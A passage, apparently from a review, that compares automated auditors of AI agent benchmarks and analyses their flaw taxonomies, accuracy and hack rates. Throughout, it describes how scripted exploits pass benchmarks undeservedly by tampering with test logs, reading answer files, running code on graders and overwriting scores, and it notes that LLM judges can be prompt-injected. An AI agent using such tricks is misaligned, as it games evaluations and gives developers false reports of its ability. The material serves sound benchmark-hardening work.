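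The results are compatible because they mostly concern different errors. In the notation of the previous section, BenchJack's classes concern how far a dishonest agent can raise *a*, the share of failed attempts that pass. Most of BenchGuard's subcategories concern *b*, the share of successful attempts that the evaluator rejects.

A developer who follows only one catalogue may reduce the number of wrong answers accepted but increase the number of correct answers rejected, or the reverse. The strict matching that Wang and colleagues recommend for short answers can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Zhu and colleagues want text matching to allow for equivalent expressions and redundant words, and BenchGuard treats an evaluator as faulty if it can't handle every valid output format. Looser matching can accept wrong answers, as WebArena's does.

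Auto Benchmark Audit puts errors that raise scores and errors that lower them into one category, evaluation issues. The category includes tests that reject valid alternatives, tests that accept trivially wrong outputs, and incorrect gold answers. A count of evaluation issues therefore doesn't show whether a benchmark's scores are too high or too low.

### Five flaws in each scheme

The next table applies the published definitions to five flaws from earlier sections. The BenchJack labels in the first three rows and the Checklist label for τ-bench come from the catalogues themselves. The other labels are inferred from the definitions.

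| Flaw | BenchJack | Checklist | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: the patch changes the reported test results | Isolation failure, trust in untrusted output or logic gap | Outcome validity by definition, task validity by analogy with SWE-Lancer | No clear place | Evaluation, loosely |
| AgentBench: the grader runs the answer as code | Code execution | Outcome validity, but no specific item | No clear place | Evaluation, loosely |
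| WebArena: the browser can open the answer file | Answer exposure | Task validity | No clear place | No clear place |
| τ-bench: a null agent passes impossible tasks | Logic gap | Task validity | Evaluation: mismatch with the instruction | Evaluation: test too broad |
| BIRD: a valid query fails when two countries tie | No class | Outcome validity | Instruction: missing information | Instruction or evaluation |

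BenchJack has no class for the BIRD flaw because a dishonest agent gains nothing when the evaluator rejects a correct query. The BenchGuard column has gaps in the first three rows because an honest agent can still get the right grade despite those flaws.

A tool can detect a flaw that fits none of its categories. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report that their auditor found leaked test suites, although none of their three definitions mentions leaks.

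### Whether the eight classes are distinct

Wang and colleagues give SWE-bench Verified the labels isolation failure and trust in untrusted output, and their detailed description of the exploit adds a third, logic gaps.

Isolation failure and trust in untrusted output are both correct labels because the exploit needs both flaws. The agent's configuration file runs inside the test framework and alters the results, which the parser then accepts. BenchGuard's instructions include a "split test", which treats two concerns as separate findings if a developer could fix one while the other remained. Here, running the submitted code in a separate process would stop the exploit, but the parser would still accept any log it received, so the two flaws are separate findings.

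The logic-gap label describes the benchmark rather than the configuration-file exploit. It fits several shortcuts in the harness that the detailed description lists, such as skipping the evaluation if a saved report already exists, but the exploit doesn't need any of them.

Chains don't explain every inconsistency, because some of the definitions overlap:

- Wang and colleagues describe trust in untrusted output as a generalisation of code execution, which makes one class a special case of the other.
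- BenchJack's instructions list an evaluator that reads the agent's logs without validation as a sign of isolation failure. It fits the definition of trust in untrusted output equally well.
- AgentBench's access to the Docker control socket is an excessive permission in one appendix and an isolation failure in another.
- Terminal-Bench illustrates trust in untrusted output in BenchJack's instructions, but the paper's main table lists it only under isolation failure.

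For seven of the ten benchmarks, the classes in the main table differ from those at the head of the detailed description, so the number of benchmarks in each class depends on which list is used. The counts below leave out classes that the descriptions mention only as aids or fallbacks. A benchmark can appear in more than one class.

| Class | Benchmarks in the main table | Benchmarks in the detailed descriptions |
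|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | 4 | 5 |
| Answer exposure | 2 | 2 |
| Code execution | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 0 |
| Weak matching | 1 | 2 |
| Logic gaps | 1 | 2 |
| Trust in untrusted output | 4 | 6 |
| Excessive permissions | 0 | 1 |

Isolation failure and trust in untrusted output are the most common flaws in both columns, so that finding holds under either set of labels. Together they affect six benchmarks in the main table and seven in the descriptions. The smaller counts are much less reliable. For weak matching, the main table lists WebArena, while the descriptions list SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The two lists for logic gaps don't overlap either.

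Counts of individual flaws have the same problem. If an auditor can file an unchecked log under either of two classes, the totals for both depend partly on which class the auditor tends to choose. Wang and colleagues found that isolation failures were less numerous than some other flaws but tend to affect every task. The first finding is weaker than the second because it relies on such counts.

The other catalogues have ambiguous cases too. In one example from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, a prompt says to sort some records, but the test accepts only an order the prompt never specified. They call this an instruction issue, but it also fits their definition of an evaluation issue, because the test rejects a valid alternative.

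When a problem could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution, BenchGuard tells the auditor to choose the instruction. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution removes two samples that the instruction doesn't mention. BenchGuard labels this an instruction error, even though its definition of a ground-truth error includes "drops data". The rule makes labels more consistent but increases the number of problems labelled as instruction errors.

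Even with this rule, the counts depended heavily on which model did the audit. On the same 50 BIXBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 20 cases of unhandled randomness and 3 of wrong logic in the reference solution, while Gemini 3.0 Flash reported no cases of unhandled randomness and 21 of wrong logic. The totals don't show whether the models found different flaws or labelled the same ones differently.

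The classes are still useful as a checklist. To count flaws, an audit could record each one once, with every label that fits, and list exploits separately, each linked to the flaws it needs. SWE-bench Verified's configuration-file exploit would then be one exploit linked to two flaws, and the saved-report shortcut would be a third flaw that the exploit doesn't use.

### Severity and coverage

A flaw's severity is how much it harms a task it affects, and its coverage is how many tasks it affects. One ScienceAgentBench instruction names the wrong input file, a flaw that Tu and colleagues rate as critical. But the benchmark has 102 tasks, so this flaw can change the overall score by only about one percentage point. By contrast, the internet connection in MLE-bench was available in every competition but was harmless until an agent used it to find the labels.

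Severity also means different things in different catalogues. BenchJack's ratings reflect how exploitable a flaw is. Auto Benchmark Audit's highest rating is for problems that make a task unsolvable, so a task that anyone can pass doesn't fit the scale. BenchGuard's scale is mostly about harm to valid solutions, although its top level also includes tasks that are "fundamentally broken". The Checklist has no severity scale. Zhu and colleagues gave a benchmark one point for each item it satisfied, whatever the consequences of failing that item. Ratings such as "critical" and "major" therefore can't be compared directly across catalogues.

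Ranking flaw classes by severity can give a different order from ranking them by coverage. Wang and colleagues rated code execution the most severe class, but unlike isolation failure, it often needed a separate exploit for each case.

Coverage also needs a definition, because a flaw in one task can affect the grades of others. OSWorld's unsafe check of favourite applications has a coverage of 1 if an auditor counts the tasks that contain the flaw, and up to 369 if the auditor counts the tasks whose scores it can change. One task can also contain several flaws, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report issues and affected tasks separately, with 14,024 major issues in 8,819 tasks.

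## How flaws are found before an evaluation

A reviewer can find many of these flaws without special tools by reading the scoring code and asking of each input, as Wang and colleagues put it, "what if the agent controlled this?"

A reviewer can find weak points without inventing an attack by first asking what damage an agent could do if it controlled each of the grader's inputs, then asking which inputs it could reach. SWE-bench's harness, for example, reads a list of required tests, a log and, if there is one, a saved report from an earlier run. An agent could remove the tests it fails if it controlled the list, report false passes if it controlled the log, and avoid grading if it controlled the saved report. A patch can affect the log but not the test list, so the reviewer checks the log first.

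Running a null agent, which does nothing, is almost as easy, and any task that gives it credit has a flaw. The agent gets credit on τ-bench's impossible tasks but scores zero on SWE-bench. A zero score rules out credit for doing nothing, but not for tampering.

### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues include both methods in their Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no items in seven groups:

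| Group | Items | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Verify the evaluation scripts before running them | An agent may have edited a script during its run |
| Input handling | 4 | Check the agent's output against the expected format | AgentBench asked for a list but accepted a single string, which it then ran as code |
| LLM judges | 5 | Remove or neutralise text that looks like an instruction | The judge may obey the answer it is grading |
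| Scoring | 5 | Handle commas, currency symbols and units explicitly | "$1,000" and "1000" may not match, or 5 miles may match 5 km |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Confirm that the harness calls the validation functions it imports | A check can be present in the code and never run |
| Permissions | 5 | Allow writing to the host only in a dedicated working directory | An agent could leave a false result where the harness will read it |
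| Adversarial testing | 2 | Attack the whole process, from set-up to score | Some exploits need several flaws in different steps |

A "yes" on the checklist doesn't always mean that the flaw is absent. For example, a developer can truthfully say that the harness removes instructions from the agent's answer, although no filter recognises every way of phrasing an instruction. The checklist also focuses on undeserved credit. It includes running an agent that should fail every task, but not running the reference solutions, which should all pass. Running the reference solutions would reveal some of the tests that reject correct work.

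Every new or revised benchmark needs a fresh review. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack because reviewing each one by hand takes too much effort.

### Static analysis

Static analysis is the automatic examination of code without running it. BenchJack comes with five tools for this, which do three kinds of work:

- **Pattern rules:** Semgrep searches the code for more than 30 patterns that Wang and colleagues wrote for benchmarks. Bandit, a security checker for Python, looks for risky calls such as eval() and exec().
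- **Container-file checks:** Hadolint and a custom analyser read the files that define the containers. They look for problems such as unnecessary permissions.
- **Data-flow mapping:** A custom program converts Python code into a tree of its grammatical parts. It uses the tree to map which files the code reads and writes, and where the agent's data enters the evaluator.

A pattern rule finds eval() easily because the function has a distinctive name. In OSWorld, such a rule would flag the line that processes the list of favourite applications, but it would also flag harmless uses of eval(), such as one that only receives text from the developers. A data-flow map can help to tell the two apart. It may not be enough for OSWorld, because the text arrives as a reply from the virtual machine and the reviewer has to know that the agent controls that machine.

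Rules that search code for distinctive names can't reliably find faulty logic. FieldWorkArena's validation function never checks the content of the agent's message, and a rule can't detect that missing comparison unless it specifies what the function should check. A rule could search for all(), the function that let Terminal-Bench pass an empty list of results, but programmers often use all() correctly, so most matches would be false alarms.

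According to Wang and colleagues, static rules are worst at covering logic gaps and prompt injection. BenchJack's instructions are to treat the tools' output as leads and check them by reading the surrounding code. They include a warning that the tools are certain to miss some flaws.

### BenchJack: reconnaissance and flaw scan

BenchJack uses a language model to read the code, so its analysis can cover a function's purpose as well as the calls it makes. The user supplies a folder, a web address or the benchmark's name. If given only a name, the model searches for the official code and downloads it. In the audit of ten benchmarks, BenchJack ran the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

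In the first stage, reconnaissance, the model works out how the benchmark produces a score. It has to find the program that starts an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task definitions and expected answers, any LLM judges, and the places where the agent's output enters the evaluator. It also describes the environment the agent runs in and estimates the cost of running the benchmark.

The model must also list every task identifier, with the path to the file that defines each task. The instructions require it to write a script that extracts the identifiers from the benchmark's own files instead of typing them by hand, which is sensible for a benchmark like NetArena, with 5,030 tasks. Without a complete list, the audit couldn't determine how many tasks a flaw affects.

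The second stage, the flaw scan, starts from the reconnaissance summary and goes through the eight classes in turn. For each class, the model states whether the flaw is present, absent or uncertain, and cites the file and line. It then writes a ledger with these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | An identifier from the list, or a label meaning every task |
| Class | One of the eight |
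| Severity | Critical, high, medium or low |
| Explanation | Why the flaw affects this task |
| Exploited | "False" until the next stage produces a working exploit |

One flaw can take up several entries in the ledger, so the number of entries can exceed the number of flaws. OSWorld's rule for impossible tasks affects 30 tasks and would need 30 entries, while a flaw in shared grading code needs only one.

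The ledger has no separate field for the file and line, so a reader has to look for them in the explanation or the model's longer answer. The four severity levels have no definitions, only an instruction that the rating should reflect the flaw's severity for that particular task, so two audits could rate the same flaw differently.

In the audit of ten benchmarks, most of the 219 flaws involved answer exposure, code execution, logic gaps or trust in untrusted output. The exploits built in the next stage confirm the flaws they use. The only evidence for the others is the model's reading of the code, and Wang and colleagues' analysis of the flaws gives no false-positive rate.

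BenchJack is also available as a "skill", a file of instructions that a coding agent follows in a single session. This version is easier to set up but lacks the full version's retries and second round of checks. Its developers warn that it can report flaws that don't exist, and they used the full version for their published results.

### BenchGuard: comparing the parts of a task

BenchJack looks for ways an agent could cheat, while BenchGuard looks for disagreements between a task's instruction, reference solution, evaluator and environment. In one BIXBench task, the instruction is to find the correlation between gene length and expression in protein-coding genes. The reference solution first removes some genes based on their expression, a step that isn't in the instruction. The instruction and the solution would each look reasonable alone, but an agent that follows the instruction may get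 a different answer from the reference.

Tu and colleagues put all four parts into one prompt, with numbered lines of code, and make one model call per task. The prompt sets out six steps:

1. Work out from the instruction what the agent has to produce.
2. Trace the reference solution and check that it produces this.
3. Trace the evaluator and check that it measures what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid format.
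4. Look for missing or contradictory information in the instruction. A column name doesn't count as missing if the agent can find it by opening the data, but an unstated choice of method does.
5. Check the environment for missing software, wrong file paths and similar problems.
6. Merge duplicates and report what is left. If one correction would resolve two findings, they count as the same error.

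BenchGuard also runs some fixed checks in ordinary code alongside the model. Each finding includes the evidence, a suggested correction, a severity rating and the model's estimate of the probability that the error is real. BenchGuard drops findings with a probability below 0.3. Tu and colleagues caution that these estimates are not calibrated, so a finding given a probability of 0.8 isn't necessarily right 80% of the time.

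BenchGuard can also take an agent trace, a record of an agent's attempt at the task. On ScienceAgentBench, the trace included the program the agent wrote, its result and the evaluation log. BenchGuard prompts the model not to assume that the agent was right. A trace can expose a problem that is hard to see in the code, for example when an evaluator rejects a correct answer because its items are in a different order. But somebody has to run an agent to produce the trace, so this mode can't be used in an audit before the first evaluation.

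Tu and colleagues tested five models on two science benchmarks. The table gives the number of known errors that each model identified exactly:

| Auditing model | ScienceAgentBench, of 12 | With agent programs | BIXBench, of 24 | With agent summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
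| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Found by at least one | 11 | 12 | 20 | 21 |

ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed all 12 errors found in BenchGuard's audits. One reference solution confused two statistical measures, and one instruction gave the wrong place to save the output. These errors had survived several rounds of human review. However, they don't indicate how many errors BenchGuard missed, because the list includes only those it found.

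BIXBench gives a better estimate of recall, the share of real errors that an auditor finds. Experts had independently revised 17 of the 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The five models together identified 20 of these exactly (83.3%), or 23 if partial matches count. The best single model identified 13 (54.2%).

Another language model judged whether a finding matched an expert's revision, and it was instructed to choose the more favourable verdict when in doubt. With two other models as judges, the combined totals were 19 and 17 instead of 20. Tu and colleagues checked the exact matches behind the 83.3% by hand and found no mistakes, which makes the main result more credible.

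Traces helped most when they were detailed. On ScienceAgentBench, BenchGuard had the agents' full programs, and no model did worse with them than without them. On BIXBench, it had only short summaries, and Claude Opus 4.6 found five fewer issues with the summaries than without them.

Precision, the share of findings that are real errors, is harder to measure. Tu and colleagues report that between 55.8% and 83.3% of each model's BIXBench findings at least partly matched an expert's revision. They call this alignment rather than precision because the experts could have missed errors. In one task, all five models' findings included an undisclosed removal of two samples in the reference solution, which the expert revision hadn't mentioned.

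Those percentages cover only the 17 tasks that the experts had revised. A developer auditing a new benchmark doesn't know which tasks are faulty and has to read the findings for all of them. The five models produced 383 findings across the 50 tasks, and 111 of them (29%) matched a known issue. Tu and colleagues sorted the other 272 by hand and judged 24 to be strong evidence of further errors. Adding these to the 111 gives 35%. Several models had reported the same problems, so the 24 findings covered five separate ones. In one, the evaluator removed the minus sign from an answer before comparing it, so it could confuse a negative number with a positive one.

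Most of the remaining findings were general complaints about the evaluator, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information the agent already had. Sorting them took less than an hour, so the false alarms were a small burden at this scale. A developer could reduce false alarms by keeping only the errors that several models report, but would also lose real ones. Of the 24 issues, 15 were found by at least two models and 11 by at least three.

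The five-model audit of 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 alone cost $5.98, or about 12 cents a task.

ScienceAgentBench's developers later released a corrected version, and scores changed in both directions. The score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, while that of a further-trained version fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on a different measure. Tu and colleagues attribute the rises to fixing tasks that had rejected valid solutions, and the fall to removing undeserved credit in the original version.

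### Auto Benchmark Audit: one procedure for 168 benchmarks

BenchGuard's standard version needs each task in a fixed layout. Auto Benchmark Audit has to handle anything from a multiple-choice question to a container full of code, so Wang, Bianchi and colleagues divide the work between two agents. The first downloads the benchmark and writes a script that lists every task with its instruction, reference answer and the paths to its tests and other files. The second audits the tasks one at a time, each in a new session. It can open files and run commands, which lets it follow references between files.

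The auditor is told to imagine five competent developers who receive the task's instruction but not its tests. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task has an issue. Severity 0 means no issue, even if the task is very hard. Severity 1 means a minor gap that a developer could close with some work, and severity 2 means a major issue, such as missing information that expertise could not replace.

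The auditor has two modes. In static mode it reads only the task's files, and in trajectory mode it also reads traces and test results from earlier agent runs. Only static mode can be used before an evaluation.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that appear in AI companies' reports on new models or that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025, and audited samples of the larger ones. The auditor reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

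The 25.7% rate covers the whole collection, which includes many sets of questions about images, medicine and other subjects, so it isn't an estimate for agent benchmarks. The rate was 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use, 14.1% for coding and 42.2% for safety. On SWE-bench Verified, the auditor reported major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks and minor ones in another 36.

Some of these findings are wrong. In a manual review of 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, 73% were correct, or 91% counting those partly correct. If the same rates held for the whole collection, 19–23% of tasks would have a major issue that the auditor correctly identified. This estimate is rough because the sample came from a few prominent benchmarks and the auditor also misses issues.

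The best evidence on missed issues comes from Terminal-Bench 2, because its maintainers had proposed corrections without seeing the audit. Those corrections covered 21 issues that could mislead an agent. In trajectory mode, the auditor identified 14 of them exactly and 3 partially. It also reported major issues in seven tasks the maintainers hadn't changed. Reviewers judged 8 of its 11 findings there correct, so neither the maintainers nor the auditor had a complete list.

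Trajectory mode finds more issues than static mode. Across several benchmarks that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited in both modes, only 53% of the issues rated major in trajectory mode were also rated major in static mode. An audit before the first evaluation could therefore miss or underrate about half of the serious issues that would show up in agent runs. Some issues, such as an environment that changes over time, can't appear until agents are run. Static mode was better at detecting leaked tests, however.

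A static audit cost about 60 cents a task with Claude Opus 4.7. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues estimate that auditing a 500-task benchmark costs $200–400.

### What the 9.9% and 9.6% increases mean

When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the tasks their auditor had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. It is unclear from the paper's summary whether these are percentage points or relative changes. An average score of 60% would rise by 9.9% to 69.9% in the first case and 65.9% in the second.

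The increases that the paper gives in "percent" are probably in percentage points. It reports an increase of 12.8 percentage points for DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, and presents this as a high result within an average of 10.5 "percent" across five benchmarks.

The size of the rise depends on how many tasks the auditor removes and how badly agents did on them. If *f* is the share of tasks removed, *p* the average score on all tasks and *q* the average score on the removed ones, then

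rise = (*p* − *q*) × *f*/(1 − *f*)

Static mode flagged 57 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 11.4% of the benchmark. Removing them could raise the average score by 9.9 points only if agents scored at least 77% overall and failed every flagged task. The published increases come from trajectory mode, which flags more tasks, so a static audit is likely to change scores less.

Trajectory mode could also bias the auditor toward flagging tasks that are merely hard, because the auditor can see which attempts failed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report a statistical test intended to rule this out. In their manual review, 23 of 25 major findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified were correct, which also offers some reassurance.

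### Comparing the three tools

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran their auditor, Auto Benchmark Audit, on BenchGuard's two benchmarks with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the same method of matching findings to known errors. Each tool's findings exactly matched 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench errors. On BIXBench, Auto Benchmark Audit identified 15 of the 24 issues and BenchGuard identified 13. Half of Auto Benchmark Audit's findings matched an issue exactly, compared with 38.7% of BenchGuard's. A difference of two issues is too small to show that one tool is generally better.

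| | BenchJack | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Ways to get undeserved credit | Disagreements between a task's parts | Gaps between the instruction and what the tests require |
| False positives | No rate for the 219 findings | 65% of BIXBench findings matched no known or likely error | 27% of sampled major findings not fully correct |
| False negatives | No independent list to compare with | 4 of 24 issues with five models, 11 with the best one | 9 of 24 on BIXBench, 7 of 21 on Terminal-Bench 2 |
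| Strongest validation | Working exploits | Errors confirmed by a benchmark's developers | Corrections that maintainers made independently |

The false-positive figures aren't comparable because the reviewers used different standards and samples. The false-negative figures are based only on exact matches with incomplete lists.

No similar test compares BenchJack with the other two, which mostly look for different errors. Auto Benchmark Audit found major issues in only 4 of FrontierSWE's 17 tasks, while BenchJack's exploit passed all 17, so a low rate of major issues is weak evidence that a benchmark is safe from cheating.

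Other teams have built more specialised auditors. ELT-Bench-Verified, by Tu and colleagues, combines a language model's analysis of failures with human checks to audit a single data-engineering benchmark.

Every recall figure here is measured against a list of errors already found, and nobody knows how many remain. Researchers could get a firmer figure by planting known flaws in a well-tested benchmark and counting how many each tool finds. The result would still apply only to the kinds of flaw they planted.

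## Reproducing a flaw and counting the tasks it affects

An auditor who has only read the code can be wrong about a flaw, because a check in another file may block the attack or the faulty lines may never run. A working exploit proves the flaw is real by getting credit for work nobody did. Running the exploit also shows how many tasks it passes, which is hard to work out by reading when hundreds of tasks share only some of their grading code.

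Under BenchJack's instructions, a flaw is exploitable only if an agent could use it to score higher than its work deserves. Other flaws go into the audit report as quality problems and don't need an exploit.

A failed exploit proves much less than a successful one, because the auditor may simply have missed a better attack.

### Rules for a fair demonstration

BenchJack's prompts turn the conditions that Wang and colleagues set for a fair demonstration into detailed rules:

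| Rule | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Start the benchmark through its official entry point, as its instructions describe | A custom grader that is easier to fool |
| Use the default scaffold or, if there isn't one, no more tools than the example agents have | An agent with powers that tested models lack |
| Change nothing in the benchmark's code before the evaluation starts | An exploit planted in advance |
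| Don't cheat with memorised answers, downloaded files or the agent's own settings | Credit that comes from somewhere other than the flaw |
| If the benchmark doesn't say how to run the agent, don't assume internet access, a stored answer file or a copy of the source code | An unusually generous set-up |
| Don't rely on a mistake by the person running the evaluation | A flaw that exists only in a misconfigured copy |

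The auditor replaces the model with a script by redirecting the network requests that the scaffold would normally send to the model. The script returns prepared replies, and the scaffold runs any commands in them, as it would for a model's replies. Every step of the exploit therefore goes through the same channel a real model would use. The script costs nothing to query and gives the same replies each time, so other people can repeat the test.

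SWE-bench Verified doesn't need this arrangement because its harness accepts finished patches. Submitting the same prepared patch for each of the 500 tasks is a fair test, since a real agent could also submit only a patch.

The rules limit the exploit's actions more effectively than the information used to design it. They allow only information that a model could observe during an evaluation, but BenchJack designs the exploit after reading all the grading code. For example, its SWE-bench Pro exploit overwrites the parser at an exact location that BenchJack found in the harness. A model taking the test might not have that information, although the public code could have been in its training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models might find it hard to create these exploits in practice. A hack rate therefore measures what an agent could get if it already had information about the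 flaw.

### Building and checking the exploit

BenchJack's exploit stage starts with the reconnaissance summary and the list of suspected flaws. It makes two calls to the coding agent:

1. In the first call, the agent writes a script that sets up the benchmark, runs the exploit from start to finish and prints the score. Its instructions are to keep the exploit simple and make it work on as many tasks as possible. It doesn't have to use every flaw on the list.
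2. In the second call, the agent rereads the script, checks it against the rules and corrects any violations. It then writes a separate list of the tasks that the exploit passed. If the exploit targets every task in the same way, the list can be a single entry that stands for all of them.

The single-session version of BenchJack has more detailed instructions for improving an exploit. After each run, the agent reads the logs of the tasks that failed, works out why they failed and changes the exploit. It stops when every task passes or when it can explain why the remaining ones still fail.

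The same coding agent writes the exploit and checks it, so the check isn't independent. The check let through at least two demonstrations that break the rules, on WebArena and MLE-bench.

### Hack rates on ten benchmarks

The hack rate is the number of tasks that the exploit passes without solving them, divided by the number of tasks in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues published these results:

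| Benchmark | Tasks | Main flaw | Tasks passed | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Trust in untrusted output | 500 | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | Isolation failure, trust in untrusted output | 731 | 100% |
| FrontierSWE | 17 | Isolation failure, trust in untrusted output | 17 | 100% |
| OSWorld | 369 | Trust in untrusted output | 369 | 100% |
| WebArena | 812 | Answer exposure, weak matching | 812 | 100% |
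| Terminal-Bench | 89 (241 in an appendix) | Isolation failure | 241 of 241 | 100% |
| NetArena | 5,030 | Code execution | 5,000 | 99.4% |
| MLE-bench | 75 | Answer exposure, logic gaps | 74 | 98.7% |
| SkillsBench | 88 | Isolation failure | 79 | 89.8% |
| AgentBench | 903 | Code execution | 300 | 33.2% |

SkillsBench and AgentBench both fall below 90%, although Wang and colleagues write that only AgentBench does. SkillsBench falls short by a fraction of a point. The exploit passed every SkillsBench task it could attempt, and it missed the other nine because their container images failed to load, not because the benchmark had any defence against it.

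AgentBench's rate is low because only the 300 database tasks use the grading code that the exploit attacked. After repairs to the benchmark, a different exploit passed 135 operating-system tasks among the other 603. It replaced programs in the agent's container, where the checking scripts ran. The scripts had also run there before the repairs, so an agent could probably have used both exploits on the original version and passed 435 of the 903 tasks, or 48%.

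If a demonstration follows the rules, its hack rate is a minimum for that version of the benchmark, because someone else may find an exploit that passes more tasks.

### Why 219 flaws matter less than a few

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, about 22 per benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared the classes by how often they occurred, how severe they were and how many tasks each flaw affected:

| Class | Frequency among the 219 | Severity and reach | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
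|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Less common | Often exploitable on every task | 4 |
| Trust in untrusted output | Common | One exploit often works on many tasks | 4 |
| Answer exposure | Common | Can cover every task, as WebArena's answer files did | 2 |
| Code execution | Common | Most severe, but often needs a separate exploit for each case | 2 |
| Logic gaps | Common | Often needs a separate exploit for each case | 1 |
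| Weak matching | Less common | Low severity | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Less common | Low severity | 0 |
| Excessive permissions | Less common | Mostly makes other flaws worse | 0 |

Wang and colleagues rate prompt injection and weak matching as the least severe classes, but their reason is slightly unclear. They explain that some flaws may not be exploitable, or depend heavily on the task and the judge, but the flaws they name are weak matching and logic gaps. They probably meant prompt injection instead of logic gaps, since only prompt injection depends on a judge.

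Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Suppose that a benchmark has *n* tasks and that flaw *i* affects the set of tasks *C*ᵢ. An agent that exploits all *m* flaws has a hack rate of at most

|*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₘ| / *n*

On a benchmark with 500 tasks, 20 flaws that affect one task each can add at most 4 percentage points to the score, and the agent may need 20 different tricks to exploit them all. A single flaw in grading code that all the tasks share can add up to 100 points with one trick. Single-task flaws matter more in small benchmarks such as FrontierSWE, which has only 17 tasks, each worth almost 6 points.

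The union also shows why two large flaws may affect no more tasks than one. NetArena's evaluator ran the agent's code, and the benchmark's public repository contained the answers. Both flaws affected the same 5,000 tasks, so having both didn't raise the hack rate. But fixing only one wouldn't have lowered the rate for an agent with internet access.

The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how easily an agent can cheat. A developer with limited time should start with the flaws that affect the most tasks, and check after each repair whether another flaw still affects the same tasks.

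### WebArena: a stand-in for too much

In the WebArena demonstration, the script also answered the calls to the LLM judge, because WebArena used the same network setting for its requests to the agent's model and to the judge.

This probably made little difference to the total, because the agent could submit the reference answer word for word. A real judge should nearly always accept an answer identical to the reference.

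A larger problem concerns the tasks in which the grader inspects a web page. For these, the demonstration replaced the real website with a stub that returned whatever content the grader required. In an ordinary evaluation, the agent works on WebArena's own shopping sites, forums and other applications. An agent that read the answer file would know what the page should contain, but it would still have to make the real site show that content, which could mean doing the task.

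Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks depended on the stub. The grader checks only the text of the answer in 335 tasks, and the exploit should work on nearly all of those without outside help. In the other 477, it checks a page's address, its content or both. The agent can open a required address legitimately, so the true hack rate is probably well above 41% (335 of 812), but the demonstration doesn't establish that it is 100%.

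A real agent would also need to know where the answer files were. The script had the full path and the task's identifier in advance. An agent could perhaps find the files by browsing the computer's folders, but this would take extra steps.

### MLE-bench: a forbidden download

The MLE-bench exploit needed the original Kaggle data, which BenchJack's rules forbid an agent to download. The exploit's result of 74 out of 75 tasks therefore applies to an ordinary run with internet access and doesn't show whether the benchmark would have been safe offline.

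Wang and colleagues report that trial and error with the grading service, which requires no download, also wins gold. MLE-bench was therefore exploitable even under the strict rules. They do not report how many competitions can be won this way, so the hack rate under those rules is unknown.

### OSWorld and FrontierSWE: totals with several causes

Of OSWorld's 369 passes, about 300 came from fabricated files and output and another 30 from declaring tasks impossible, for a total of about 330, or 89%. The remaining 39 or so apparently came from running code on the grading computer and overwriting scores there.

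A real agent could do this, so it doesn't break the rules. But the code runs only when OSWorld grades the one task with the unsafe check. It can then tamper with the scores of tasks that haven't been graded yet, so the gain may depend on the order of the tasks. Wang and colleagues state that they verified every task from start to finish for the two SWE-bench benchmarks, but they make no such statement for OSWorld, so 330 is a safer figure than 369.

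When Wang and colleagues tested a repaired version of FrontierSWE, they couldn't reach the benchmark's real container images, so the harness used minimal substitutes in which most tasks had an empty project folder. Some grading scripts stopped early because files were missing, which left the agent's false reward in place. Those scripts might have run further with the real images.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the original demonstration used the same substitutes. The exploit in that demonstration didn't depend entirely on an early stop, because it also replaced the Python interpreter that calculated the reward. The result of 17 out of 17 is plausible, but somebody should repeat it with the real images.

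### Terminal-Bench: 89 or 241 tasks

Wang and colleagues list Terminal-Bench with 89 tasks in their main table, but their detailed description gives a result of 241 out of 241. The two numbers probably refer to different versions. Version 2.0, which Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced together with a rebuilt harness called Harbor, has 89 tasks. The detailed description combines an evaluator that reads test results from the terminal screen, as the older harness did, with a reward file of the kind that Harbor reads.

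The exploit prints passing results and writes a winning reward, so it would probably work on either version if the test script downloads its tools the same way in both. The 100% rate is therefore more credible than either task count. However, a developer who wanted to repeat the test wouldn't know which version to install.

Terminal-Bench's newer numbering system would make such a result easier to interpret. Under the rules published with version 4.0, a change in the first number means that evaluators must rerun their agents. A change in the second means that they only need to regrade existing runs, for example because the maintainers removed a reward hack from a verifier. A change in the third leaves old results valid. A hack rate needs an equally exact version number, since a change to the verifier can lower the rate to zero.

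### Full runs and samples

If a benchmark is costly to run, BenchJack's exploit may cover only one or two tasks of each type, but must cover at least five to ten in total.

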